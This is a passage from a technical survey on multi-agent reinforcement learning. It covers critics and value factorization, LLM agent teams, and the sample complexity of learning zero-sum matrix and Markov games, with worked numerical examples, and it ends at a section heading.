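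QPLEX can fit the whole table exactly. It splits each agent's scores into the value Vᵢ of its best action and an advantage Aᵢ, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. In simplified form, the joint value is

Q(h, a) = Σ [Vᵢ(hᵢ) + λᵢ(a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

The weights λᵢ must be positive but may depend on the whole joint action. Let Vᵢ = 4 for both agents, with an advantage of −1 for actions 2 and 3. If only one agent takes action 1, a weight of 20 on the other agent's advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If neither takes action 1, two weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Positive weights keep the value of every other joint action below 8, so IGM still holds.

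In principle, QPLEX can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. Amato points out that the usual implementation computes its weights from the state instead of the joint history, which removes this guarantee when agents have partial views. The learner also has to try the best joint action often enough to learn its value. If both agents favour action 2 and each independently choose at random one time in ten, they both take action 1 about once in 900 plays.

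### Whether a centralized critic helps

Amato summarizes analyses by Xueguang Lyu and co-authors from 2021 and 2023 that compared centralized critics, which receive all the information available in training, with decentralized critics, which receive a single agent's history. In these analyses, both kinds give the same expected policy update once they are accurate. In practice they perform similarly in many tasks, and the centralized critic is sometimes worse.

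In the team game, while the partner chooses at random, a centralized critic values an agent's action 1 at 8 a third of the time and at −12 otherwise. A decentralized critic gives the average, −5.33, each time. The expected update is the same, but the centralized values have a standard deviation of about 9.4, so the agent needs many samples to average out the variation. If the partner then switches permanently to action 1, the centralized critic immediately gives the right value, 8, while the decentralized critic still gives −5.33 until it has learned from new plays. Centralized critics therefore tend to have less bias and more variance. They are also harder to learn for large teams.

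The best-known practical comparison was between MAPPO and independent PPO (IPPO), which computes each agent's advantage from that agent's own history. IPPO still counts as CTDE in Amato's broad sense if the agents share network parameters during training. MAPPO and IPPO usually performed about equally well on the standard benchmarks of the time, though a version of MAPPO did better when its developers hand-picked the relevant information for the critic. One common benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), is nearly fully observable, so a centralized critic may have helped little there.

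According to *MA-VLCM* (2026), centralized critics also need many samples when their inputs are high-dimensional, and they rarely carry over to variations of a task. The paper proposes building the team's critic from a pretrained vision-language model, which already has general knowledge of images and text.

### Chaining the agents' critics

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) addresses the failure in which each agent averages over its partner's current behavior. Its method, agent-chained policy optimization, treats a simultaneous decision as a sequence. The first agent sets its action probabilities, and each later agent sets its own based on those of the agents before it. No agent learns which action another has drawn. If all the agents observe the full state and carry copies of the earlier agents' policies, each can calculate the earlier agents' probabilities without any messages.

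Each agent has its own critic, and the first agent's critic learns from the second agent's critic, which estimates how well the team will do given the first agent's probabilities. Only the last critic in the chain learns directly from the reward and the value of the next step. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the separate policy updates add up to the exact gradient for the joint policy, without assuming that the joint value is a sum or monotonic mixture of individual values.

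In the team game, if the first agent commits to action 1, the second can respond with action 1 and the team earns 8. If the first agent commits to action 2, the best response earns 0. Once the second agent has learned to respond well, the first agent's critic values actions 1 and 2 at 8 and 0, whereas the earlier methods valued them at −5.33 and −4.

Matsunaga and colleagues use a similar game in which matching actions give a reward of 5, 10 or 20 and any mismatch gives -20. Both agents initially chose the action worth 5 with probability 0.6. Independent updates settled on that action. Alternating updates, in which one agent learns while the other stays fixed, also settled there because neither agent can gain by changing alone. Agent-chained updates reached the reward of 20. The proof of convergence to the best joint policy assumes that there are few enough states to list and that every agent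 sees the full state. When agents see only part of the state, each has to predict the earlier agents' probabilities from its own history, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The tests used ACPPO, a version built on PPO with the same settings as MAPPO. The clearest gains came in a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and return shelves. ACPPO beat every other method there, and its lead was largest with 8 and 12 robots, when the space was most crowded. QMIX learned nothing useful there.

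The results were closer on SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark. The table gives mean returns over five training runs, with standard errors for ACPPO. HAPPO is a PPO method that updates the agents one at a time.

| Battle | VDN | QMIX | HAPPO | ACPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.20 | 16.53 | 15.93 | 16.98 ± 0.47 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 11.77 | 14.33 | 11.81 | 12.82 ± 1.39 |
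| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 14.74 | 14.53 | 13.39 | 15.23 ± 0.30 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 11.59 | 13.50 | 10.57 | 13.98 ± 1.43 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 13.38 | 14.61 | 10.77 | 13.52 ± 1.18 |

ACPPO came first in three battles and QMIX in the two Zerg ones. ACPPO's leads over QMIX are all smaller than 1 point, little more than the noise between runs. So value factorization is still competitive on this benchmark, although it failed in the warehouse.

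In a test without the chain, Matsunaga and colleagues also gave MAPPO's policies the same predictions of earlier agents' probabilities but left its critic unchanged. Performance stayed close to that of ordinary MAPPO. The extra inputs alone added little, so the gain came from how the critics used the central information. However, the chain makes each decision slower. The last of 12 agents has to run 11 other policies before its own, and the whole team makes 66 extra policy calculations per step.

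### Learning from a central teacher

Another approach trains teacher policies with access to central information, then trains separate student policies to imitate them. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes several of these methods. In IGM-DA, the teachers receive the global state, while the students receive only their own observations and are penalized by an extra loss for differing from their teachers. CTDS instead gives the teachers an unlimited field of view. In MACPF, the teachers choose actions in order, and each takes into account the actions already chosen.

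Most central policies cannot be reproduced exactly by agents that each act only on their own observations. Suppose two agents each receive one of two observations and choose one of two actions. A central policy assigns one of four joint actions to each of the four pairs of observations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic central policies. An agent that sees only its own observation has 2² = 4 policies, so only 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 can run without communication. This share shrinks rapidly as observation histories get longer.

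A student can also learn a poor policy by imitating a good teacher. For example, two robots might have to leave a building together by the left or right exit, when only one is open and only the second robot can see which. A central teacher sends both to the open exit and always earns 1. The first robot's student has to imitate this without seeing the exits, so it picks each exit half the time, and the team earns 0.5. The first robot might also be able to call for help, which earns the team 0.8 whatever the second robot does. Calling for help would be better for separate robots, but the teacher never does it, so the student has no example to copy. Amato likewise expects these methods to do poorly when the central solution differs too much from what separate agents can do.

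Zhou and colleagues propose removing the central information gradually. In their method, CADP, the agents exchange messages during training, and each agent's network gives the messages weights that add up to 1. Once the team plays well, an extra loss term pushes each agent's weight on its own message towards 1 and its weights on the others' messages towards 0. Training on the team's reward continues meanwhile, so the agents can look for behaviour that works without messages. Afterwards, each agent can drop the part of its network that handled messages. In StarCraft II and a football simulator, CADP outperformed existing methods, including teacher-student ones.

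### Teams of language models

Researchers have recently applied CTDE to language models that divide up a task. Each agent's observation is a prompt, its action is a whole written response, and the team receives one reward for the combined result. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids a centralized critic because critics scale poorly to the enormous number of possible prompts and responses. Its method, MAGRPO, has the team answer the same prompts several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. If four attempts earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and every agent updates its policy using these same advantages.

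In one test, two 3-billion-parameter models wrote Python programs together. One wrote a helper function while the other wrote the main function, without communicating. Before training, their combined programs passed 40.1% of the tests on a set of problems suited to teamwork. After training for single-turn collaboration, they passed 71.2%, compared with 66.7% for a single trained 7-billion-parameter model.

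Group averages require many more responses in longer tasks, because every attempt at one turn needs its own group of attempts at the next. With n agents, K attempts per turn and H turns, one episode takes nK(Kᴴ − 1)/(K − 1) responses. For two agents and four attempts per turn, that is 8 responses over one turn and 680 over four. Training with a critic takes only one response per agent per turn, or 8 for two agents over four turns, because the critic learns to estimate the later rewards.

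*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared group averages with both kinds of critic. Two agents worked together on five tasks: summarizing posts, expanding abstracts into introductions, writing code, building words from blocks in Minecraft, and building a Minecraft house while spiders attacked. The writing tasks took one turn, coding took up to two, and building took up to four. The building scores are the number of blocks shared by the built and target structures, divided by the number in either. All scores below are percentages, averaged over five runs.

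| Task | Single larger model, trained with a critic | Team, group averages | Team, decentralized critics | Team, centralized critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 94.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 95.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Code | 62.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Words in blocks | 49.8 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| House | 55.9 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

The choice of critic made almost no difference in the writing tasks, where feedback came immediately. Those scores were also based on simple measures, such as the relative length of the two texts and the use of transition words. In coding, group averages nearly matched the centralized critic but took about 5,000 training steps to stabilize instead of 2,000. The centralized critic had its largest advantage in word building, scoring 68.5% against 44.6% for decentralized critics. Both kinds of critic received the turn number and the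 team's progress, so this gap probably comes from the joint history. Without that history, the decentralized critics failed to converge as non-stationarity built up over the four turns.

The comparison with the single model is less even, because that model had only one turn and no feedback, while the teams could revise their code and buildings. The single model still built the better house. The teams' main advantage in the writing tasks was speed. Two smaller models working in parallel produced summaries in 1.8 seconds, while the single model took 4.0 seconds.

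Even with a centralized critic, a team can do worse than a single agent. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, tested six tasks for two agents. In one, the first agent could only read a file system and the second could only change it. The team trained with an ordinary centralized critic succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a single trained agent with both abilities. The single agent also did better at gathering information across languages. Dividing the file task mostly added handovers, because the second agent had to wait for the first to find each file.

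Chen, Liu and Amato improved the team by giving each agent a small network that keeps a running summary of the task. During training, this network learns from the complete record of each episode to predict hidden facts and the partner's next action, much as Kraemer and Banerjee's learners predicted what they would not see during execution. The centralized critic combines the summaries. The critic is no longer used at deployment, but each agent keeps its summary network, which uses only information available to that agent. Success on the file task rose to 73.0%, and on a similar task with a simulated phone from 59.2% to 77.5%. The test sets were small, with 13 file tasks and 15 phone tasks.

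The critic can also be a language model. In *LangMARL* (2026), a central model reads the record of a whole episode and writes an assessment of what each agent contributed. An optimizer then revises each agent's policy, which is also written in ordinary language. Each agent later acts on its own policy without the critic.

The Minecraft house-building task is the closest of these experiments to a contest, because spiders interfere with the builders. The team trained with a centralized critic kept 86.4% of its health, compared with 43.8% for the team trained with decentralized critics. But the spiders are part of the simulated environment in both training and testing, so they are not an unknown opponent.

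## Estimating an unknown payoff matrix from noisy plays

A learner that controls both players can estimate a payoff matrix by playing each pair of actions many times and averaging the results. The averages are never exact, so a strategy that is safe in the estimated game may be less safe in the real one. The difference depends on the number of plays, and some games need far more plays than others.

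At the start, the learner knows which actions each player has but not their payoffs. In each round it picks action i for one player and action j for the other, and observes a noisy payoff whose mean is Aᵢⱼ, the entry in row i and column j of the payoff matrix. In the attacker and keeper game, the observed payoff is 1 for a goal and 0 for a miss. The learner records both actions with every outcome, because from outcomes alone it couldn't separate the payoffs from the other player's habits. After the last round, it must recommend a strategy.

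Martin and Sandholm (2020), in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, study this arrangement for games that exist only as a simulator, such as war games, trading simulations and video games, where each play can be expensive. Payoffs during learning don't count. Only the recommended strategy x̂ does, and its opponent is an adversary who knows the whole game. The measure of failure is

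max min u(x, y) − min u(x̂, y),

where u is the expected payoff, each minimum runs over the opponent's strategies y, and the maximum runs over the learner's strategies x. The first term is the value of the game, so this is the exploitability of x̂.

A learner that has seen few plays should account for its uncertainty about the payoffs rather than simply solve the game it thinks most likely. Martin and Sandholm recommend the strategy whose worst-case payoff is highest on average over the learner's beliefs. Suppose the learner knows three entries of the attacker and keeper game exactly, but believes that a low shot against a keeper who comes out scores with chance 0 or 0.5, each equally likely. The average is 0.25, the true figure, and solving the average game gives the usual answer of shooting low with probability 2/3. The worst-case payoff of that strategy is 0.33 if the scoring chance is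 0 and 0.5 if it is 0.5, or 0.417 on average. The recommended strategy is to shoot low with probability 4/7, which has a worst-case payoff of 0.429 in both cases.

### How many plays are enough

A simple method is to play every pair of actions equally often, then solve the game whose payoffs are the observed averages. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) gives a short proof of how many plays this takes for an m by n matrix. The proof assumes the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

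1. After N plays of one pair, the chance that the average is wrong by √(2 ln(2/δ′)/N) or more is at most δ′.
2. There are mn pairs. With δ′ = δ/(mn), the chance that any of the averages is wrong by that much is at most δ.
3. Setting the error to ε/2 and solving for N gives N = 8 ln(2mn/δ)/ε² plays of each pair.
4. The payoff of two mixed strategies is a weighted average of the entries, so it too is now within ε/2 of its estimate.
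5. Let x and y be the equilibrium strategies of the estimated game. In that game no other strategy beats x against y. In the true game another strategy might be worth ε/2 more than estimated and x might be worth ε/2 less, so switching can gain at most ε. The same holds for the other player.

A pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The same reasoning shows that the exploitability of x is at most ε, because the worst-case payoff of x is at least the value of the estimated game minus ε/2, and the estimated value is at least the true value minus ε/2.

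For a 2 by 2 game with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8 × ln(160)/0.01, or about 4,060 plays of each pair. Outcomes that can only be 0 or 1 are less noisy, which cuts the number to a quarter, or about 1,015. An attacker who practises 4,060 shots in all, split evenly among the four pairs, can then be 95% sure of finding a strategy that has at least a 0.4 chance of scoring against any keeper. Getting within 0.01 of the value takes a hundred times as many shots, about 101,500 for each pair.

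Exploitability can be well below the bound. Suppose the learner estimates the lob's chances correctly but estimates the low shot's as 0.70 and 0.30 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. Both errors are 0.05, the maximum allowed for ε = 0.1. In the estimated game, the attacker shoots low with probability 1/1.4, or about 0.714. In the real game, a keeper who always comes out reduces this attacker's chance of scoring to 0.464, so the exploitability is 0.036, compared with the bound of 0.1.

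The number of plays needed per pair grows only logarithmically with the size of the game. With 100 actions for each player and outcomes of 0 or 1, it rises from 1,015 to about 2,580. But this game has 10,000 pairs, so the total is nearly 26 million plays.

### Why some games need fewer plays

For some matrices, no method can find an approximate equilibrium with fewer than about 1/ε² samples. Maiti and colleagues show that many games need fewer, at least when the goal is what they call an ε-good pair of strategies, whose payoff against each other is within ε of the game's value.

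The attacker and keeper game shows where the saving comes from. If the attacker shoots low with probability p and the keeper stays with probability q, the chance of a goal is

1/2 + 1.5 (p − 2/3)(q − 1/2).

Setting p and q to 0 or 1 in this formula gives the four entries of the payoff matrix. If both strategies are off by 0.1, the payoff is off by only 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.015. The strategy errors shrink like 1/√N as the number of plays N grows, so their product shrinks like 1/N, and it takes about 1/ε plays to make the product as small as ε.

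The factor 1.5 is what Maiti and colleagues call D. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), D = a − b − c + d, which here is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0 + 1. When |D| is large, the same errors in the entries move the equilibrium less, and the number of plays needed falls to about 1/(ε|D|).

The learner must also find out whether the game has a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes. It would have one if the low shot scored more often against a keeper who came out than against one who stayed, because the keeper would then always stay and the attacker would always shoot low. To rule this out, the learner has to tell apart entries in the same row or column, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the smallest difference between two such entries. In this game Δ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

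If the game has a single equilibrium and both players randomize in it, the number of samples for an ε-good pair is therefore of order

min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|)}} × ln(1/δ).

Maiti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat this rate, and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, the attacker and keeper game needs on the order of 1/(0.01 × 1.5) ≈ 67 samples, compared with 10,000 in the worst case. If a 2 by 2 game has several equilibria, Δ is 0 and the worst-case rate applies.

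These figures leave out large constants and logarithms. The matching algorithm plays all four pairs equally until its smallest estimated gap is at least ten times its margin of error. It then uses its estimate of D to calculate how many more plays it needs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first stage takes up to about 60,000 plays of each pair in the attacker and keeper game, and the second about 100,000. The algorithm's upper limit for any 2 by 2 game is about 461,000. The guaranteed reduction in plays is a factor of about three, although the rates differ by a factor of 150.

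### A good pair can contain a bad strategy

An ε-good pair of strategies gives a player no guarantee if the opponent departs from it. Suppose the learner recommends that the attacker always lob and that the keeper stay half the time. This pair is ε-good for every ε because its payoff is exactly 1/2, the value of the game, but always lobbing is the most exploitable strategy.

In the formula for the chance of a goal, the attacker's error has little effect when q is close to 1/2, but an unknown keeper may choose any q. Against the worst choice, an attacker who shoots low with probability p loses 0.75 × |p − 2/3|. An error of 0.1 therefore lowers the chance of a goal by 0.075, five times as much as when the keeper's strategy is also off by 0.1. This loss is proportional to a single error, which shrinks only like 1/√N. With 67 plays of each pair, the attacker's exploitability could easily be around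 0.06, even though the two estimated strategies would earn within about 0.01 of the game's value against each other.

A designer who will meet unknown opponents therefore needs an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is always ε-good as well. Its cost depends on how evenly the players mix. Let r be the larger of the two players' smaller equilibrium probabilities. The attacker lobs with probability 1/3 and the keeper takes each action half the time, so r = 1/2. Maiti and colleagues write r in terms of differences between payoffs, and prove that the number of samples is of order

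min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², r²/ε²}} × ln(1/δ).

The table gives these orders of magnitude for three games at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the matching game, one player earns 1 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The lopsided game has rows (1.1, 1) and (0, 1.1), so each player takes one action about 92% of the time.

| Game | D | Smallest gap Δ | r | Samples for an ε-good pair | Samples for an ε-Nash equilibrium |
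|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and keeper | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67 | 2,500 |
| Matching | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Lopsided | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 100 | 100 |

Only the lopsided game can be made safe with few plays. Its players rarely use their second action, so a small error in an entry hardly changes their strategies. In the other two games, the number of plays needed still grows with 1/ε². Maiti and colleagues' algorithm for ε-Nash equilibria saves plays only when it estimates r to be below 1/8. In the attacker and keeper game it would play every pair the full number of times, so the simple method is already about as good as any there.

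### Choosing which pairs to play

Larger games leave more room to improve on equal sampling, which plays every action equally often even though many may have no place in a good strategy. Guarantees for methods that sample unevenly bound either the number of plays needed to find a good answer or the loss during learning, which is the Nash gap summed over T rounds. The table gives these rates without constants and mostly without logarithms. The symbol Δ denotes the smallest loss a player suffers by deviating alone from a pure equilibrium, except in the two rows for exploring and eliminating, where it is the gap between a worse pair and the equilibrium.

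| Rule | Games covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Play every pair equally often | All | mn/ε² plays |
| Run two separate no-regret learners | All | (m + n)/ε² plays |
| Discard half the rows or columns at a time | Pure equilibrium | (m + n)/Δ² plays |
| Explore, then commit | Pure equilibrium | Total gap √T |
| Eliminate pairs | Pure equilibrium | Total gap log(TΔ²)/Δ |
| Nash Thompson sampling | Single equilibrium | Total gap √T, or log T if it is pure |

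With 100 actions on each side, two separate learners need about 200/ε² plays, while the bound for equal sampling is 10,000/ε². However, separate learners do not produce a payoff matrix.

#### Exploring where the equilibrium seems to be

Martin and Sandholm compare rules that keep a record of every pair but choose what to play next from the learner's current beliefs. The greedy rule plays the strategies that look best so far. It does well at first and then gets stuck. Suppose the first low shot against a keeper who comes out happens to go in, so a greedy learner estimates that shot's chance of scoring at 1, while its other estimates are about right. The keeper now seems better off staying and the attacker better off shooting low, so the learner plays that pair forever and never again tries the low shot against a keeper who comes out. The strategy it finally recommends, always shooting low,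 has exploitability 0.25.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem. In each round the learner draws a whole payoff matrix from its beliefs and plays an equilibrium of that matrix. After a single lucky goal, the learner is still very uncertain about the low shot. Many of the matrices it draws will give that shot a much lower chance of scoring, and in some of those the equilibrium will have the keeper come out again.

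Martin and Sandholm tested each rule 1,000 times on a randomly generated game with 10 actions for one player and 2 for the other, and measured the exploitability of the final recommendation. Choosing pairs at random and always choosing the least-played pair did about equally well. A greedy learner that explored at random one time in ten did better. The best were Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB, which favours strategies whose worst-case payoff might still turn out to be high. Thompson sampling takes less computation because it solves one sampled game per round instead of many. The ranking was the same in several other generated games, but they give no bound on the number of plays.

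#### When the equilibrium is pure

If neither player needs to randomize, the learner is looking for the cell with the highest payoff in its column and the lowest in its row. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) adapts two standard methods to this search, with one learner controlling both players.

Explore-then-commit plays each pair of actions k times, picks the pair that looks like the equilibrium, and plays it for the remaining rounds. The best k depends on the gap Δ between the equilibrium and the alternative. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis calculate k for the simplest case, in which one player has two actions and the other has only one. For 10,000 rounds and noise with standard deviation 0.5, k is about 100 when Δ is 0.5 and about 1,290 when Δ is 0.1. A designer seldom knows Δ in advance. The √T rate also comes from this case, which is barely a game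 because only one player has a choice.

Their elimination method does not need this knowledge. It starts with a large tolerance, plays every remaining pair, and drops any pair where a player could gain more than the tolerance by switching. It then halves its estimate of the gap and repeats. In simulations on 2 by 2 games with pure equilibria, elimination lost less than both explore-then-commit and Tsallis-INF, the algorithm for separate learners that Ito and colleagues analysed.

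However, dropping single pairs has a weakness in larger games. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the following matrix of the row player's losses, where ε is small and unknown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

The pair of row 3 and column 3 has a Nash gap of 2ε, so it is an equilibrium only if ε is 0. To measure ε, the learner has to play row 2 with column 3, or row 3 with column 2. Both pairs have a gap of 1 + ε, so they look like early candidates for elimination. Once the learner eliminates them, it cannot tell how good the remaining pair is. This cannot happen in a single-player problem, because playing an action always shows how good it is.

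*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that discards whole rows and columns instead. To remove rows, it estimates a value near the middle of each column and finds the column where that value is lowest. It then samples this column carefully and discards the half of the rows that earn less in it. The equilibrium row survives because it earns at least the value of the game in every column, while the middle of the chosen column lies below that value. The algorithm removes columns in the same way and stops when at most two rows and two columns are left.

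The number of plays needed depends only on the entries that share a row or column with the equilibrium. Each adds 1/d², where d is the difference between its payoff and the equilibrium payoff, and the sum matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In a 100 by 100 game where all these differences are 0.5, the sum is 198 × 4 = 792. The corresponding sum for sampling all 10,000 entries to the same precision is 40,000.

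The three methods for pure equilibria don't help the attacker, who has to play a mixed strategy. In each of the four pairs of pure strategies, one player would do better by switching.

### Thompson sampling with one learner in control

Thompson sampling can handle mixed equilibria, but until recently little was known about how fast it learns them. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse a plain version called Nash Thompson sampling:

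1. Play every pair of actions once.
2. For each entry, draw a value from a normal distribution centred on its current average, with variance σ²/N after N plays of that pair, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
3. Compute an equilibrium of the matrix drawn.
4. Draw one action for each player from the equilibrium strategies, independently, and observe the payoff.
5. Update the average for that pair and return to step 2.

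If the true game has exactly one equilibrium, the total Nash gap over T rounds grows at most like √T, or like log T if that equilibrium is pure. Growth is slower in the pure case because a small error in the estimates leaves the strategies unchanged, so the learner loses only in the rounds when a wrong action looks best. When both players mix, every error shifts their probabilities a little, so each round has some loss. Abe and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on √T in the worst case.

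The guarantee relies on central control of both players. In earlier work that Abe and colleagues cite, Thompson sampling could keep losing at a constant rate against an opponent whose play kept the payoffs hidden. An opponent cannot do this to a learner that draws one matrix and plays both sides of its equilibrium. The proof shows that the learner's chance of drawing a matrix close enough to the true one never falls below a fixed minimum, where "close enough" means that the learner will play, and so observe, all the action pairs that matter.

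The average of the strategies played has a Nash gap of at most the total divided by T. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, as with separate learners, but this learner also produces a payoff matrix. Abe and colleagues also give the exact constant in front of √T. If all four pairs in the attacker and keeper game had normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, the constant would be about 2.3, and the average gap after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.023.

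This measure counts the loss from every weak strategy the learner plays while learning, but those losses do no harm in a simulator. If the learner instead played each of the four pairs 2,500 times, with the same noise, and solved the estimated game once at the end, the calculated expected gap of that solution would be about 0.008. Solving the estimated game after 10,000 rounds of Thompson sampling gives nearly the same figure, because the equilibrium is so close to even mixing that the learner plays all four pairs often.

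The benefit should be greater in games with many actions outside the equilibrium, because these actions add only a term that grows like log T. The constant in front of √T depends only on the noise and the equilibrium strategies. Abe and colleagues ran six games for 100,000 rounds, including random ones with 25 and 50 actions per player. Nash Thompson sampling had the smallest total gap in all six, including one that the theory doesn't cover because it has several equilibria. The algorithm of Hait and colleagues did about equally well on the game where both players mix all their actions.

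That algorithm has a stronger guarantee, which matters if training may stop at any moment and the designer has to deploy the latest strategy. After t rounds, the gap of the current strategies is of order 1/√t with high probability in any game. Mixing the best estimate with some uniform exploration guarantees only 1/t^(1/4), so, ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100. Hait and colleagues get the faster rate by solving a modified version of the estimated game, in which a penalty keeps every action's probability above zero. Their learner must see both players' actions. Without that information, no method can guarantee better than 1/t^(1/4) with high probability.

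### Games with many actions on both sides

The exact account of which games are easy covers only small matrices. Suppose the attacker gains a third option, a shot at the near post that scores with chance 0.5 if the keeper stays and 0.4 if it comes out. Against a keeper who mixes evenly, the shot scores with chance 0.45, which is 0.05 below the value of the game, so it isn't part of the equilibrium. The learner has to discover this before it can treat the game as 2 by 2. In the analysis by Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, the number of plays needed depends on this gap, slightly rescaled. Ruling out the shot takes about 455 plays of each pair of actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

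When one player has only two actions and the equilibrium is unique, the other player never needs more than two. If both players have many actions, the learner doesn't know how many the equilibrium uses, let alone which. There is also no formula as simple as the one for 2 by 2 games to show how an error in one entry changes the solution. In *Open Problem*, Maiti (2025) asks how few samples are enough for a general matrix, as a function of the matrix itself, when the learner may sample any entry. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) instead studies how to lose little while learning against an opponent the learner does not control.

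*An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) makes some progress on general matrices, including those with several equilibria. Its algorithm samples every entry equally and solves the estimated game. It then tries leaving out one action at a time, and drops the action if the value hardly changes. Once every remaining action matters, it collects more samples and repeatedly re-solves the smaller game as they arrive. The number of samples grows like mn/ε, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the game, whereas equal sampling needs mn/ε².

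The ε in this result is a bias, which limits how far the algorithm's answer is from an equilibrium on average over many runs. A single run can be further off. Jiang and Zhang point out that a high-probability guarantee for the strategy itself would take several runs. A designer who has to deploy one strategy against an unknown opponent would need to do those runs, or play each pair 8 ln(2mn/δ)/ε² times, the basic bound that holds for a matrix of any size.

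## Learning games with states, hidden information or only past records

A payoff matrix describes one simultaneous choice. The standard model of a longer contest is a Markov game, in which play moves through a set of states. At each state, both players choose an action at the same time, and their joint action determines the payoff and the probability of each next state. A central learner therefore has to estimate these transition probabilities as well as the payoffs.

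### Solving a game backwards

Suppose the attacker and keeper game starts a moment earlier, while the attacker is still far from goal. The attacker can shoot early or run on, and the keeper can wait or rush out. An early shot scores with probability 0.2 if the keeper waits and 0.6 if it rushes. If the attacker runs on and the keeper waits, the players reach the position where the original game begins. If the attacker runs on and the keeper rushes, they reach that position with probability 0.2, and otherwise the attacker loses the ball.

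The original game is worth 1/2 to the attacker, so running on is worth 0.5 against a keeper who waits and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 against one who rushes. The earlier state then has a payoff matrix of its own:

| | Keeper waits | Keeper rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot early | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Run on | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker's maximin strategy is to shoot early half the time, which guarantees a scoring chance of 0.35. In general, the value V(s) of a state is the value of the matrix game with entries

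Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where a and b are the two players' actions and r is the immediate payoff. If the game has a fixed number of steps, the learner starts at the last one and works back. Otherwise it repeats the calculation for all states until the values settle.

A wrong transition probability does the same kind of harm as a wrong payoff. If the learner estimates that the attacker gets past a rushing keeper with probability 0.4, when the true probability is 0.2, it will shoot early only 3/7 of the time. A keeper who always rushes then limits the attacker's expected payoff to 0.314, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.036.

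Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analyse the simplest method of this kind. The learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. It tries every joint action in every state N times, takes the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated game. With S states, A and B actions for the two players, and payoffs between 0 and 1 at each step, the total number of samples needed for an ε-Nash equilibrium is of order

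S × A × B / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The result assumes a solver whose strategies change little when the values change little. For 10 states, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 million samples. Raising γ to 0.99, so that the players look about ten times further ahead, multiplies this by 1,000.

The sampling doesn't use the payoffs, so a designer who later changes the scoring can reuse the same data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner must sample before it knows the payoffs, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If the learner knows the payoffs in advance, the proven minimum number of samples depends on A + B instead of A × B, which is 20 instead of 100 with ten actions each. Plain sampling can't benefit from this knowledge because it tries every joint action equally often.

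Many simulators can only start at the beginning of a game, so the learner also has to reach the informative states itself. The usual approach adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the learner has seldom tried. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) presents such a method, which needs a number of samples within a factor of min{A, B} of the known minimum. Bonuses are hard to calculate when a neural network represents the game, so *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) avoids them. Its learner computes an equilibrium of the game it has estimated, then shifts the estimate towards games that fit the data but in which the players could gain by leaving that equilibrium. It then plays each player's best deviation against the other's equilibrium strategy and adds the results to its data. For a payoff matrix described by d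 parameters, this method needs on the order of d²/ε² samples.

### A world model for games with hidden information

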